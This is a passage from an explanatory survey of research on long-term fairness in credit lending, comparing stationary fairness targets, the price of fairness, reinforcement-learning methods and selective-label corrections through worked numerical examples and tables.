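| Retrained, stronger penalty | More negative | Near zero | Everyone |
| Fixed rule with a stationary target | Positive, a little below the highest | Close to zero in the long run | Fewer than would repay, by a similar margin in each group |

The retrained rule with the stronger penalty achieves fairness by lending to everyone. The profit per applicant is then the qualification rate minus 0.8, which is negative when fewer than 80 per cent of applicants would repay. With the weaker penalty, group B received fewer loans than group A, and its approval rate varied much more from round to round.

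The comparison favours the fixed rule in two ways. The retrained models approve anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50 per cent, although the lender breaks even only at 80 per cent. The rule labelled profit-maximising therefore makes many loans that lose money, so the small difference in profit between it and the fair fixed rule does not measure what fairness costs the lender. The fixed rule was also computed from the true repayment probabilities and dynamics, while the others learned from samples, and this advantage explains some of its steadiness.

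The experiment shows that, under these dynamics, a lending rule can be both profitable and fair in the long run. Rateike and colleagues solved the problem for four values of the tolerance ε, and the resulting rules reached nearly the same distribution and similar profits.

### The same end from different starting populations

The researchers then applied one rule, computed with ε = 0.01, to ten randomly drawn starting populations. The starting scores affected the path and how long convergence took, but each group reached the same distribution in all ten cases.

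They conclude that a lender could compute a rule from one institution's records and use it at another with different applicants, if people with a given score repay at the same rate in both places and their scores respond to lending decisions in the same way. Each group's stationary distribution depends on its own chain, so the true positive rates would still match at a bank with twice as many group B applicants. But the most profitable way to make them match might be different there, just as the best pair of cut-offs in a single round depends on group sizes.

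### Two targets under three kinds of dynamics

Rateike and colleagues next compared the equal-opportunity target with the qualification target under one-sided dynamics and two alternatives. Under recourse dynamics, refused applicants work to improve their scores. Under discouraged dynamics, refusal sets them back, for instance because they cannot borrow for education. The table gives the assumed chances for someone in the second-highest of the four categories. (The labels on the published probabilities are inconsistent. This reading gives both groups the same recourse and discouraged dynamics, as the workshop version of the paper says they have.)

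| Dynamics | Refused, would have repaid | Refused, would have defaulted | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 3% up, 7% down | 3% up, 7% down | 60% up (40% for group A in the main version) | 90% to the lowest |
| Recourse | 43% up, 7% down | 23% up, 7% down | 60% up | 90% to the lowest |
| Discouraged | 3% up, 47% down | 3% up, 67% down | 60% up | 90% to the lowest |

The equal-opportunity rule earned the most profit under all three. The qualification rule made a small total loss because its no-loss condition applies only at the stationary state, and the lender can lose money before reaching it.

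In the one-sided case, the qualification rule was fairer than the equal-opportunity rule for about 40 rounds, measured by the cumulative gap in true positive rates, but then became highly unfair. The equal-opportunity rule accumulates most of its gap early, while the groups' scores are still far apart, and adds at most 0.01 a round once it has converged. The qualification rule doesn't limit the gap, so its total keeps growing.

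The policy's end state looks good by its own standard. About 80 per cent of each group would repay, but the lender approves only about 40 per cent. Even if every approved borrower repaid, the true positive rate would be about 50 per cent, so the lender refuses at least about half of the people who would repay.

If approval and repayment rates are nearly the same in both groups, the remaining unfairness must come from which applicants the lender approves. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 80 would repay, and the lender approves 40 in each. If 36 of group A's borrowers repay and 28 of group B's, the true positive rates are 45 and 35 per cent. Borrowers repay 64 of the 80 loans, or 80 per cent, so the lender breaks even. The no-loss condition covers both groups together, so safe loans in one group can pay for risky ones in the other.

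A lender with this target refuses good borrowers because of the assumed dynamics. The transition probabilities determine how likely an applicant must be to repay before a loan raises their expected category in the next round. The figures below count each category as one step and use the 60 per cent chance of rising after repayment.

| Category | One-sided | Recourse | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
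| Lowest | Any chance | 55% | Any chance |
| Second-lowest | 60% | 86% | 22% |
| Second-highest | 75% | 92% | 49% |
| Highest | Never | Never | 75% |

Under one-sided dynamics, a person in the highest category cannot rise. If they repay, their prospects are the same as after a refusal, and if they default, they almost certainly fall to the bottom. A lender concerned only with future repayment ability would therefore refuse all of them. In the lowest category, a default does the borrower no harm and a repayment helps. But the lender loses money on loans to people at the bottom and profits only from people with more than an 80 per cent chance of repaying. A lender pursuing the qualification target would therefore lend to strong applicants only as far as it needs the income.

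Recourse dynamics make refusal even more attractive, because refused applicants improve anyway, without risking default. Under these dynamics, the qualification rule refused every applicant in group A, including those very likely to repay, but kept lending to group B at about the rate at which its members would repay. Rateike and colleagues do not explain why the rule treated the groups differently, and the figures in the table seem to support refusing most of group B as well. Group B's repayment probabilities may differ enough from group A's to explain the result, or the search may have stopped before it found the best rule.

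How quickly scores change also affects the qualification rule. When a repaid loan raised a borrower one category with probability 0.4, the rule approved few people in group B. At 0.6 it approved more of them, and at 0.8 the groups' approval rates were about equal. Faster progress makes a loan worthwhile for weaker applicants, so the repayment probability required in the second-lowest category falls from 70 per cent at the slowest speed to 53 per cent at the fastest. The equal-opportunity rule approved similar shares at all three speeds.

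Rateike and colleagues take these results as a warning against pursuing a good distribution of repayment ability without also requiring fair access to loans. Adding equal opportunity to the qualification target would not necessarily solve the problem. A lender that approves nobody has a true positive rate of zero in every group and makes no loss, and under recourse dynamics this may be close to the best rule for raising qualification. A more useful addition, which they mention as an option, is to require that approval never becomes less likely as the score rises. This would prevent a lender from approving people with low scores while refusing those with high scores, but the lender could still refuse everyone unless there were also a minimum approval rate.

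### Unfairness on the way to the target

Under the equal-opportunity rule, approval and repayment rates differed greatly between Black and white borrowers for about the first 20 rounds. If a round is one year, the lender treats the groups unequally for about two decades before the target takes effect.

A second experiment allows a rough estimate of how much unfairness builds up before convergence. Rateike and colleagues applied the method to the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, where the decision is whether to release someone before trial. With known dynamics, the gap in true positive rates was 0.0089 at the stationary state, which would add up to about 1.8 over 200 rounds. The actual total was 3.3, so nearly half of the unfairness came from the period before convergence. That period did not reduce total profit, meaning here the value of correct release decisions minus the losses from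 wrong ones, which was 9.81, almost exactly 200 times its stationary value.

A lender could avoid the unfair period by imposing the constraint in every round while still maximising profit over many rounds. Deng and colleagues do this with a rule that may change over time. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* also requires fairness at each step, and adds that a lender can steer the population towards states where fairness costs the lender less. Such a lender gives up the single fixed rule and may have to make many unprofitable loans at the start, when the groups are furthest apart. A one-off subsidy to group B could also narrow the early gap without changing the stationary state.

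The stationary state is an average, and in a finite population the realised rates keep moving around it, much as the college applicants in Pokharel and colleagues' model drift apart by chance and come back together. If a group has 1,600 people who would repay and each has an 80 per cent chance of approval, chance typically moves its true positive rate by about one percentage point. A smaller lender would often exceed a tolerance of 0.01 even with a perfectly designed rule.

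Equal rates between groups can also hide unequal treatment within them. In long simulations with an equal-opportunity criterion, *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) found that under one policy 21 per cent of one group never received a loan. In Rateike and colleagues' simulations, everyone has some chance of moving to any category in each round, so nobody is refused forever if the rule approves people in at least one category of their group. Under recourse dynamics, the qualification rule approves no category in group A, so it does not meet this condition. In a real population, where people may move between categories more slowly, a person could spend a whole working life below the cut-off while the group's true positive rate stayed on target.

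### When the target is out of reach or the model changes

The two targets compared above always have a solution, because lending to everyone satisfies equal opportunity and lending to nobody satisfies the no-loss condition, but a combination of conditions may have none. In the two-score example with a break-even point of 0.8 and groups of equal size, the most profitable fair rule earns 0.035 per applicant, compared with 0.0375 without the constraint. A lender that approves every High applicant and requires at least 0.036 per applicant therefore cannot satisfy equal opportunity at the stationary state. Equal qualification rates may also be impossible if the groups' dynamics differ too much.

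Wen and colleagues prove that a fair rule may not exist, even in their simpler sense of fairness, when the benefit of a decision depends on a person's circumstances. If the benefit is just getting the loan, a fair rule always exists, since the lender can give everyone the same chance of getting one. They also show that the best fair rule may have to randomise, as the one in the two-score example does.

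Rateike and colleagues argue that if their problem has no solution, no other method can keep the population in the desired state. Keeping it there requires a rule that leaves the distribution unchanged, and any such rule would be a solution. The argument is sound for a constant population under the same assumptions. It does not cover targets that a lender meets only on average over a cycle, and a search that finds no solution may have missed one.

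The method also assumes that the dynamics and repayment probabilities stay constant until the population converges. Rateike and colleagues suggest recomputing the rule whenever these change, which works if changes are slow compared with convergence. But they also argue against methods that learn by repeatedly updating the rule, because the effects of a loan may take years to appear, with some loans lasting up to 30 years. The same delay is a problem for a target that takes 20 rounds to reach. In that time, a recession or a new scoring formula could easily change the probabilities, and the population would start moving towards a different state, which might not be fair.

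Four score categories are also a coarse description of borrowers. The model gives everyone in a category the same repayment probability and prospects, whether they are just below a cut-off or far below it. Even the COMPAS experiment uses only 12 combinations of age and criminal record. Rateike and colleagues acknowledge that larger or continuous sets of scores would make the optimisation harder, and leave these cases to future work.

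## Does a fairness constraint still cost the lender in the long run?

In the earlier Low and High example, a lender that switches from approving only High applicants to approving everyone meets equal opportunity. Its profit falls at first because each loan to a Low applicant loses 0.1, but it ends up higher as borrowers gradually reach High, where each loan earns 0.2.

| Profit per member | High only, every round | Everyone, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Long run |
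|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.118 | 0.134 | 0.14 |
| Group B | 0.05 | −0.025 | 0.043 | 0.076 | 0.102 | 0.11 |

In total, the lender is worse off for four rounds and better off from the fifth, in both groups.

The recovery depends on how many borrowers rise after repaying. Someone who rises from Low to High earns the lender an extra 0.2 a round for five rounds on average, or 1.0 in all. Six in ten Low borrowers repay. If a share s of those who repay then rise, a loan to a Low applicant costs 0.1 now and brings in 0.6s later, so it is profitable only if s is more than one in six. In the example, s is one in two. If it were one in ten, lending to everyone would earn only 0.085 in group A and 0.027 in group B in the long run, less than lending to High applicants alone. A lender that kept approving all High applicants could meet equal opportunity more cheaply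 by also approving about a third of group B's Low applicants. With groups of equal size, its long-run price of fairness would be about 6 per cent.

These sums also treat later profit as equal to profit today. If one in two repaying borrowers rises, a loan to a Low applicant is profitable only if the lender values the next round's profit at 71 per cent or more of this round's. If a round is a five-year loan, the lender's discount rate can be at most about 7 per cent a year. Losing borrowers to competitors has the same effect as discounting. If more than about 29 per cent of them left each round, the loans would be unprofitable even for a lender that did not discount.

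The constraint raises profit only for a myopic lender, because a lender that maximised long-run profit would lend to everyone anyway. Whether fairness appears to cost the lender money therefore depends partly on which unconstrained lender the researchers use for comparison.

### How much one round can cost

Jabbari and Wang's *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* builds on the model of Liu and colleagues. It sorts applicants into four categories by whether the lender can expect a profit and whether the borrower can expect a higher score. The last column of the table applies these categories to the lender that breaks even at 80 per cent in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

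| Category | Lender's expected profit | Borrower's expected score change | Repayment probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable and improving | Gain | Rise | 80% or more |
| Extractive candidates | Gain | Fall | None |
| Investment candidates | Loss | Rise | 67% to 80% |
| Unprofitable and degrading | Loss | Fall | Below 67% |

The extractive category is empty whenever the lender's break-even point is stricter than the borrower's, as Liu and colleagues assume.

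Their fairness criterion limits the gap between the two groups' mean scores after the lender has made its loans, which is different from equal opportunity. They define the price of fairness as the largest loss in any possible population, and prove that in a single round this price can come arbitrarily close to 100 per cent as the permitted gap shrinks.

Suppose the two groups are the same size and have almost the same scores. Everyone in group A is certain to repay, while everyone in group B repays with a probability just above one half, the lender's break-even point. A borrower's score rises 10 points after repayment and falls 10 points after default. Lending to all of group A therefore raises its mean score by 10 points, while lending to group B hardly changes its mean. If the means must stay within one point of each other, the lender can approve only a tenth of group A and loses 90 per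 cent of its profit. The case is contrived because a tiny difference in score has to separate certain repayment from an even chance of repayment.

Jabbari and Wang prove a similar result for groups that are nearly identical. They assume the lender makes no loans to the lowest category, which contains almost everyone in both groups. The groups differ only in the remaining few, who bring in all the profit. But if only 1 per cent of each group can borrow, loans worth 10 points each can move a group's mean by at most a tenth of a point, so a lender with a permitted gap of one point would lose nothing. The price is close to 100 per cent only if the permitted gap is much smaller than the small difference between the groups.

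They also look for conditions under which the constraint costs less in a single round. Their guarantee is weak because the upper limit they prove for the price is always above 87.5 per cent.

### Lending as an investment

Jabbari and Wang consider a lender that operates over many rounds. It starts by lending to everyone in the profitable and investment categories, in both groups, and keeps lending to each person until they default. Each repaid loan raises the borrower's score, and they assume that each rise cuts the chance of default by at least two thirds. If 1 per cent of borrowers default in the first round, at most about a third of 1 per cent default in the second and a ninth of 1 per cent in the third. The expected total is at most about 1.5 per cent, and everyone else reaches the highest score, where they never default. Because the early losses are finite and the profits continue indefinitely,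 the price of fairness falls to roughly the size of the initial default rate.

The proof requires defaults to be very rare from the start. The permitted default rate is group A's advantage among the people who can borrow, divided by the highest possible score and by a large constant. If the advantage is 10 points on a 100-point scale and the constant is 10, at most one borrower in a hundred may default. A loan that safe loses money only if a default costs the lender more than 99 times what a repaid loan earns. For a lender that breaks even at an 80 per cent repayment rate, the theorem would then cover a population in which the investment category is empty.

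The theorem also requires that the same share of each group can borrow, a condition that Jabbari and Wang do not state. They reason that once every reliable borrower has reached the highest score, any remaining gap must come from the people the lender never approves, but this is true only under that condition. Suppose 80 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B can borrow, both groups' borrowers have an average score of 80, and everyone else has a score of 20. The mean scores are 68 and 50. When all the borrowers reach 100, the means rise to 84 and 60, and the gap grows from 18 points to 24. If 99 per cent of the people with loans and 30 per cent of the others would repay, the true positive rates at the start are 93 per cent in group A and 77 per cent in group B, so the rule does not meet equal opportunity either.

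In lending, the shares are usually unequal. In the Federal Reserve's data, Black people were about three times as likely as white people to be in the lowest fifth of credit scores.

Under a second theorem, which does not require defaults to be rare, the constraint costs the lender nothing. The theorem assumes that the lender makes many loans to each person before adjusting their score, so that luck averages out. If scores move two points up or down and the process lasts 100 rounds, the lender must make about 92 loans to each person before every adjustment. The theorem also assumes that a loan raises everyone's expected score, however low their current score, which leaves nobody in the lowest category.

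In both theorems, a rise in score is permanent because scores fall only after a default and borrowers with the highest score never default. In the Low and High example, borrowers also fall back for other reasons. If group A's High members fell back with a probability of 0.4 a round instead of 0.1, a rise would be worth only two rounds of profit, and more than four in ten repaying Low borrowers would have to rise for lending to them to be profitable.

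### The simulation with a million borrowers

Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people for 100 rounds. Group A, with 70 per cent of the population, had a mean score of 90 out of 100, and group B had a mean of 70. The chance of repaying rose linearly with score, which breaks their assumption about how quickly defaults decline. They compared four lending rules. The investment rule maximised expected score growth, a myopic rule maximised immediate profit, and the other two limited the expected gap between the groups' mean scores in every round, one to a small amount and the other to zero. The investment rule narrowed the gap and earned more in total than the other three.

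In the paper, a repaid loan earns the lender 2 and raises the borrower's score by 2 points, while a default loses the lender 2 and lowers the score by 14 points. These values contradict the paper's assumption that the lender needs a higher repayment probability to break even than the borrower does, and the two default losses look swapped. If they are exchanged, the lender breaks even at a repayment probability of 87.5 per cent, and the borrower's score rises on average when the probability is above 50 per cent.

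A typical member of group B then starts with a 70 per cent chance of repaying. The lender expects to lose 2.8 on the first loan, and the score rises by 0.8 points on average. New loans to this person break even after about 16 rounds, and the lender recovers its earlier losses after about 34. From then on it earns nearly 2 a round, so the rule does very well over 100 rounds. But a lender that discounted future profit by more than about 4 per cent a round would lose money by lending to this person.

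None of the other three rules takes future outcomes into account. The simulation therefore shows that a lender that invests can outperform a myopic one even when defaults are fairly common, but it does not measure how much a fairness constraint would cost a lender that was already investing.

### When a fairer rule is better for both sides

Valdrighi and colleagues ask whether a fairer rule could be better for both the lender and the applicants after one round of feedback. The lender gives fairness a weight between 0 and 1 when it sets its cut-offs. After it makes loans and the scores change, it applies the same cut-offs again. One rule beats another if, in the second round, it does at least as well on both profit and fairness, and better on at least one.

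Lending to people just below the break-even point costs little, and they may become profitable. Suppose the lender breaks even at 0.8 and a repaid loan raises a borrower's repayment probability by 0.06. An applicant at 0.79 costs the lender 0.01 now. This borrower repays with probability 0.79 and returns at 0.85, where a loan earns 0.05, so the expected gain in the next round is about 0.04. A borrower who defaults falls below the cut-off and costs nothing more. For an applicant at 0.75, the lender loses 0.05 now and expects to gain less than 0.01 later.

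For an applicant exactly at the break-even point c, the later gain is

c × (ρ₊ − c),

where ρ₊ is the repayment probability after a repaid loan. This is positive whenever repayment improves a borrower's prospects at all. The effect of a refusal does not appear in the formula, because a refused applicant stays below the cut-off and brings in nothing.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove that some positive weight on fairness then does better than no weight, provided they measure unfairness by the refusal rate of the worse-off group. They call this Rawlsian fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls. Under this measure, a higher weight never reduces approvals in either group.

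A test of the result used the 2003 credit scores, with 88 per cent white and 12 per cent Black applicants. A default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned and lowered the borrower's score by 150 points, and a refusal lowered it by 50. The test varied how many points a borrower gained by repaying.

| Points gained by repaying | Weights below this are worse for at least one side and better for neither | Cut-off for Black applicants at this weight |
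|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the cut-off for Black applicants was about 655, and the cut-off for white applicants did not change in any of these runs. In the first two settings, the new cut-off is about 655 minus the points gained by repaying. At that cut-off, the lowest-scoring applicants the lender accepts will just reach its break-even score in the next round if they repay.

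The comparison leaves out the first round's losses. A weight of 0.19 implies that the last Black applicant the lender approves has only about a 51 per cent chance of repaying. The lender expects to lose about twice the profit on a repaid loan, and if the borrower repays, it only breaks even on the next loan. A lender that added up both rounds would set its cutoff much closer to 655. A small weight is still profitable over the two rounds, because the first loss is tiny just below the break-even point. The weights also have no meaning outside this experiment, since they depend on how the researchers scale the cost of a refusal against the lender's profit.

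### When fairness means refusing more of group A

The results change if unfairness is measured as the difference between the groups' refusal rates. The lender can then reduce it by refusing more people in group A as well as by approving more in group B, and Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a higher weight on fairness never lowers group A's cut-off. Refusing a break-even applicant in group A costs the lender nothing today, but it gives up the later profit from a borrower who would probably have improved.

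In the experiment with 75 points for repaying, putting a weight near 0.4 on this kind of fairness raised the cut-off for white applicants from about 600 to 700. White applicants were the large majority, so the lost profit on them outweighed the gain on Black applicants, and the lender did best with no weight on fairness. If each marginal borrower is worth the same to the lender in the next round, the lender gains only if it adds more borrowers in group B than it turns away in group A. The lender also has to stop applying the fairness constraint before group B becomes better off than group A, or the gap may grow again in the other direction.

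Equal opportunity also compares the groups, and a myopic lender usually meets it partly by raising group A's cut-off. The most favourable result in the paper therefore does not carry over to equal opportunity.

### Accuracy can improve because borrowers get worse

Valdrighi and colleagues warn against judging the lender by accuracy instead of profit. Accuracy counts as mistakes both loans to people who default and refusals of people who would have repaid. Accuracy can therefore improve when refused applicants become less creditworthy.

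Suppose 100 applicants each have a 40 per cent chance of repaying and the lender breaks even at 50 per cent. If it refuses them all, it makes 40 mistakes, because 40 would have repaid. Now suppose a fairness constraint makes it lend to all of them. Sixty default, and each default cuts that borrower's chance of repaying to 10 per cent. In the next round the lender approves the 40 who repaid, of whom 24 default, and refuses the other 60, of whom 6 would have repaid. It now makes 30 mistakes instead of 40, but the number of people who would repay has fallen from 40 to 22, and the lender has lost money in both rounds.

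The researchers ran an extreme version on the credit data, in which repayment and refusal left scores unchanged and a default lowered them by 150 points. As the weight on fairness rose, Black applicants became less likely to repay and the accuracy measure improved, but the profit measure never improved. Dankloff and colleagues' simulation of borrowers in a social network reports accuracy rather than profit, so it cannot show how much money the constraints would have cost a lender.

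### Helping the worst-off first

A related paper, *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics* (Wu, Abebe and colleagues, 2025), studies a population's average welfare instead of profit. It compares two ways of giving out a fixed amount of help. A Rawlsian planner always helps the people with the lowest welfare, while a utilitarian planner helps those who will gain most from it immediately. Everyone who gets help becomes better off and everyone else becomes worse off. Better-off people gain more from help, and worse-off people lose more without it.

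The utilitarian planner ends up helping the same few people forever, while everyone else declines at the fastest rate. The Rawlsian planner lifts the whole population to a level where help is most effective and losses are smallest. In the long run, average welfare grows by

(M/N) × f − (1 − M/N) × g

a round under either planner, where M is the number of people helped, N is the population and f is the largest gain from help. For the Rawlsian planner g is the smallest loss without help, and for the utilitarian planner it is the largest.

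Suppose a planner can help three people in ten each round. Those helped gain between 6 and 10 points of welfare, and the rest lose between 1 and 2. Average welfare then grows by 2.3 points a round under the Rawlsian planner and 1.6 under the utilitarian one. The Rawlsian planner does better only if there is enough help. Three people gaining at least 6 points each outweigh seven losing at most 2 each, but two people gaining 6 each would not outweigh eight losing 2 each. If help is so scarce that no policy can keep everyone's welfare from falling over time, the utilitarian planner does better because it keeps a few people's welfare rising.

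Wu and colleagues simulated this starting from American household incomes, dividing the population into 206 units and helping one at a time. The utilitarian planner was ahead for a few hundred rounds before the Rawlsian planner overtook it. Helping people at random led to the same long-run growth as helping the worst-off, but more slowly, so most of the benefit came from spreading help around.

The result applies only partly to lending. Help in this model always raises welfare on average, whereas a loan can lower a borrower's credit score, and the planner does not have to make a profit. The Rawlsian planner's advantage comes entirely from the assumption that going without help hurts the worst-off most. In further simulations where everyone without help lost the same amount, the two planners did equally well. Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal leaves scores unchanged, so a lender in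 their model has no such loss to prevent.

### When the trade-off persists, shrinks or reverses

A fairness constraint keeps reducing the lender's profit if loans do not make borrowers less likely to default. *Simulating Eutopia* models a lender serving 12,000 men and 12,000 women. Repaying a loan makes a borrower wealthier, and people apply more often when their group is wealthier and has received more loans, but each person's probability of default never changes. A loan that is unprofitable today would therefore be unprofitable in every later round. The table compares the rules after 3,000 periods of lending, under a learning method that accounts for applicants' reactions.

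| The lender's aim | Total profit (millions) | Final wealth gap |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.91 | 47 |

The equal opportunity lender earned almost the same profit as the profit-only lender, and the difference is within the variation between runs. But most of the wealth gap remained. The lender met the criterion early, after which the penalty no longer affected its decisions, and men went on to make four times as many applications as women. Closing the wealth gap cost about a third of the profit. A small loss of profit can therefore mean that the constraint changes very little.

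The cost shrinks if loans improve borrowers' prospects, but it does not disappear. In the Low and High example with a break-even point of 0.8, the lender loses 0.2 on a Low loan and recovers 0.15 of that through the chance that the borrower later rises to High. If the lender always approves High applicants and recomputes its rule each round, the price of fairness is 80 per cent in the first round and about 7 per cent in the long run. Rateike and colleagues also found a small loss, though the lender they used for comparison was not truly maximising profit.

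The trade-off can reverse only if the later profit from a loan exceeds its immediate loss, as in the Low and High example with a break-even point of 0.7. The lender must also be able to wait for borrowers to improve and keep those who do. Even then, equal opportunity raises profit only if the lender would otherwise have refused those borrowers and gains more from them than it loses by refusing more people in group A.

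## What can a lender do without knowing how borrowers respond to decisions?

Whether a fair lending rule recovers its cost depends on how scores change after a repaid loan, a default or a refusal, which a real lender does not know in advance. The lender can estimate these changes from past records or learn them by trying out decisions on applicants. It can also simulate many possible patterns of change before it lends, to find out which of its assumptions affect the result.

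### Estimating the dynamics from past records

A lender can get the repayment probabilities it needs for the matrix P from its past loans, but only if past approvals depended solely on score and group. Loan officers who also judged applicants in person probably approved the better risks at each score. For refused applicants, the lender needs to know only how their scores changed on average, which it can work out from credit bureau records. It doesn't need to know which of them would have repaid.

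Rateike and colleagues tested how well their stationary-target method works with estimated dynamics. They again used the COMPAS data on pre-trial release, which covers 5,278 defendants, and treated going two years without a new arrest as the equivalent of repaying a loan. COMPAS describes each defendant at only one moment, so they simulated a past decision-maker and the resulting changes in defendants' records. They estimated the dynamics from released defendants only and assumed that detention leaves a person's count of past offences unchanged. A lender cannot safely assume that a refusal leaves an applicant's record unchanged.

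The table compares the rule computed from these simulated records (offline) with three others. The cold start begins with a guess, draws 500 defendants at a time and recomputes the rule eleven times, until it has used as many people as the offline method. The warm start begins with the offline estimates, then applies its rule to the whole population and updates the estimates for ten rounds. The break-even point is 0.6 and the target gap in true positive rates is 0.01. Profit again means the value of the release decisions.

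| Source of the dynamics | Final gap | Total gap, 200 rounds | Final profit per round | Total profit, 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.009 | 3.3 | 0.0489 | 9.81 |
| Offline | 0.070 | 13.0 | 0.0486 | 9.76 |
| Cold start | 0.080 | 15.4 | 0.0425 | 8.35 |
| Warm start | 0.010 | 5.1 | 0.0486 | 9.35 |

The offline rule ended with a gap seven times the target, but its total profit was only half a per cent below that of the rule computed from the true dynamics, so a lender who tracked only profit would not notice the problem. The warm start reached the target but earned about 4 per cent less than the offline rule, because it was still learning in the early rounds. The cold start was worst for both the lender and the borrowers.

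In the Low and High example with a break-even point of 0.8, an error in the estimated dynamics can also hurt borrowers without hurting the lender. The fair rule approves two in eleven of group B's Low applicants, because half of the Low borrowers who repay then rise to High. Suppose the lender wrongly estimates from its records that three-quarters of them rise. It then expects group B to improve faster and approves only one in seven. Group B's true positive rate settles at 56 per cent instead of 60, and the lender earns slightly more than under the correct rule. With only 12 repaid loans on record, chance would produce an estimate that high about 7 per cent of the time. Since the rule is fixed, the gap lasts until someone estimates the dynamics again.

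The size of the error varies. In other runs on the same data, with the same break-even point and tolerance, the rules based on estimated dynamics came closer to exact equality than the rule based on the true dynamics. At a break-even point of 0.75, those based on estimated dynamics fell slightly outside the tolerance. It made little difference whether the past decision-maker had released people at random or released fewer Black defendants. The amount of data, and how well it covered every kind of defendant, seemed to matter more.

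The researchers also ran the test on credit, with 50,000 people drawn from the 2003 score data and two invented lending histories. In one, the lender had approved half of all applicants at random. In the other, it had approved 10 per cent of low scorers in both groups, but 90 per cent of white high scorers and 30 per cent of Black high scorers. Rules based on either history earned about as much as the rule based on the true probabilities. But they produced a larger gap in true positive rates between the groups, and the gap was largest with the biased history. That history also led to the most loans for Black borrowers, some of whom were probably unable to repay.

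### Learning by trial

In reinforcement learning, a program applies a rule, records the reward that follows each decision, and shifts the rule towards decisions that bring more total reward over many rounds. In lending, the reward is profit, with a limit on unfairness or a penalty for it. The program does not need to know in advance how borrowers respond to decisions, but it needs applicants to try decisions on.

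Wen and colleagues (final version 2021) developed an early method for a lender that doesn't know how borrowers respond to decisions. *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as explore-then-commit. The lender first tries out decisions to see how people respond, then settles on one rule and keeps it. The method works only with a finite list of scores and decisions. Applicants in the initial period are harmed by any bad decisions made during the experiment, and the lender does not correct its mistakes afterwards.

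Yin and colleagues propose an algorithm that keeps learning. It treats the distribution of the whole population as the state and a complete lending rule as a single decision, so cut-offs can take any value. Learning runs in episodes of H rounds each. After K episodes, the regret is the total reward lost compared with the best rule that satisfies the fairness requirement, and the distortion is the total shortfall in fairness. The researchers prove that, with high probability, both stay below a constant times

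H²√(d³K),

where d is the number of features that describe the system.

Both totals grow with √K, so the average error per episode shrinks, but halving it takes four times as many episodes. If a round is a year and an episode lasts ten rounds, a hundred episodes take a thousand years, unless the lender can run them side by side in separate populations. The guarantee also allows some episodes to be less fair to borrowers than required, because distortion adds up fairness across episodes and fairer ones can make up for them.

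The proof assumes that rewards, fairness and the chances of each next state are all linear in the d features. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real systems often violate this, so they also try a deep-learning method that has no guarantee. They report that, in their simulations, such methods can find rules that give up immediate profit to move the population to a better long-run state. The theory also assumes that the lender observes the whole population, including how many people in each group would repay, which selective labels make impossible.

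### Why a lender's own records always look fair

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* drops this last assumption. It first shows that a lender who measures equal opportunity on its own borrowers always finds a gap of zero. The lender approved all of these borrowers, so the true positive rate among them is 100 per cent in every group, no matter how many good applicants it refused.

To measure the real gap, the lender has to predict what refused applicants would have done. The researchers' algorithm, SELLF, fits a predictor to the repayments it has observed and fills in "would repay" or "would default" for everyone else. The measured true positive rate is then

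true rate × (1 − rε/φ),

where r is the group's refusal rate and φ is its qualification rate according to the filled-in records. The predictor's average error on refused applicants is ε, which is positive if the predictor is too optimistic.

The example with two groups of a hundred applicants shows how misleading this can be. In group B, 27 of the profit-maximising lender's loans were repaid, and 23 of the 70 applicants it refused would also have repaid. It therefore lent to 54 per cent of the applicants who would repay, compared with 84 per cent in group A. Suppose the predictor is right about group A but expects only 5 of the 70 refused applicants in group B to repay. The measured rate for group B is then 27 out of 32, or 84 per cent. The lender now measures no gap between the groups, although it has made no more loans and the true gap is still 30 points.

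An algorithm that only minimises the measured gap may exploit errors of this kind. SELLF therefore keeps the measured gap below half the tolerance and an upper estimate of the distortion from wrong predictions below the other half. For equal opportunity, both limits shrink further as that distortion grows. The lender can meet the limit on distortion by predicting better or by refusing fewer people in the group whose outcomes it predicts badly.

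A predictor trained only on borrowers learns from people who looked safe to the lender. SELLF corrects for this by giving more weight to borrowers who resemble refused applicants. If the lender approves one in ten applicants at some score, each of those loans also represents nine refusals. SELLF calculates the weights from the chance of approval under any of the lender's past rules, not just the current one, so that fewer weights are extreme.

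The weights can be calculated only if everyone the lender might refuse has had some chance of approval. A fixed cut-off doesn't meet this condition, because no one below it gets a loan and the lender collects no repayment data on them. A lender that wants to measure equal opportunity this way has to make some decisions at random, even though a cut-off in each group would be the most profitable rule if the lender knew everyone's repayment probability.

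SELLF also adds a penalty that grows when approved and refused applicants become too different. In a test that used equal accuracy as the fairness measure, the largest weight for the disadvantaged group rose above 150 without the penalty, compared with about 10 for the other group, so a few unusual loans could dominate the estimate. A penalty that was too strong made the lender approve too many people and produced the largest fairness gap.

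### The lending simulation

The researchers simulated borrowers with scores from 1 to 10, starting from the 2003 data for Black and white Americans, with half the population in each group. A repaid loan raises the score by one point, a default lowers it by one, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. The lender breaks even when the probability of repayment is 0.8. The researchers trained each method for 500,000 steps, then ran the resulting rule for 10,000 more. They set the tolerance for the gap in true positive rates between the groups at 0.05.

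The baselines include PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that changes the lending rule in small steps and here optimizes only for profit. Three others have a fairness constraint but calculate it only from approved applicants. An "oracle" version of one of these three also has data on whether each refused applicant would have repaid.

| Method | True gap | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, profit only | 0.38 | 625 |
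| Three fairness methods that ignore selective labels | 0.30 to 0.41 | 627 to 630 |
| Oracle | 0.05 | 157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 246 |
| SELLF, refusing anyone with an approval probability below 25% | 0.05 | 326 |

The three methods that ignore the problem behave almost exactly like PPO. Their measured gap is always zero, so their fairness penalty never applies, and the true gap in the whole population is 30 to 41 percentage points.

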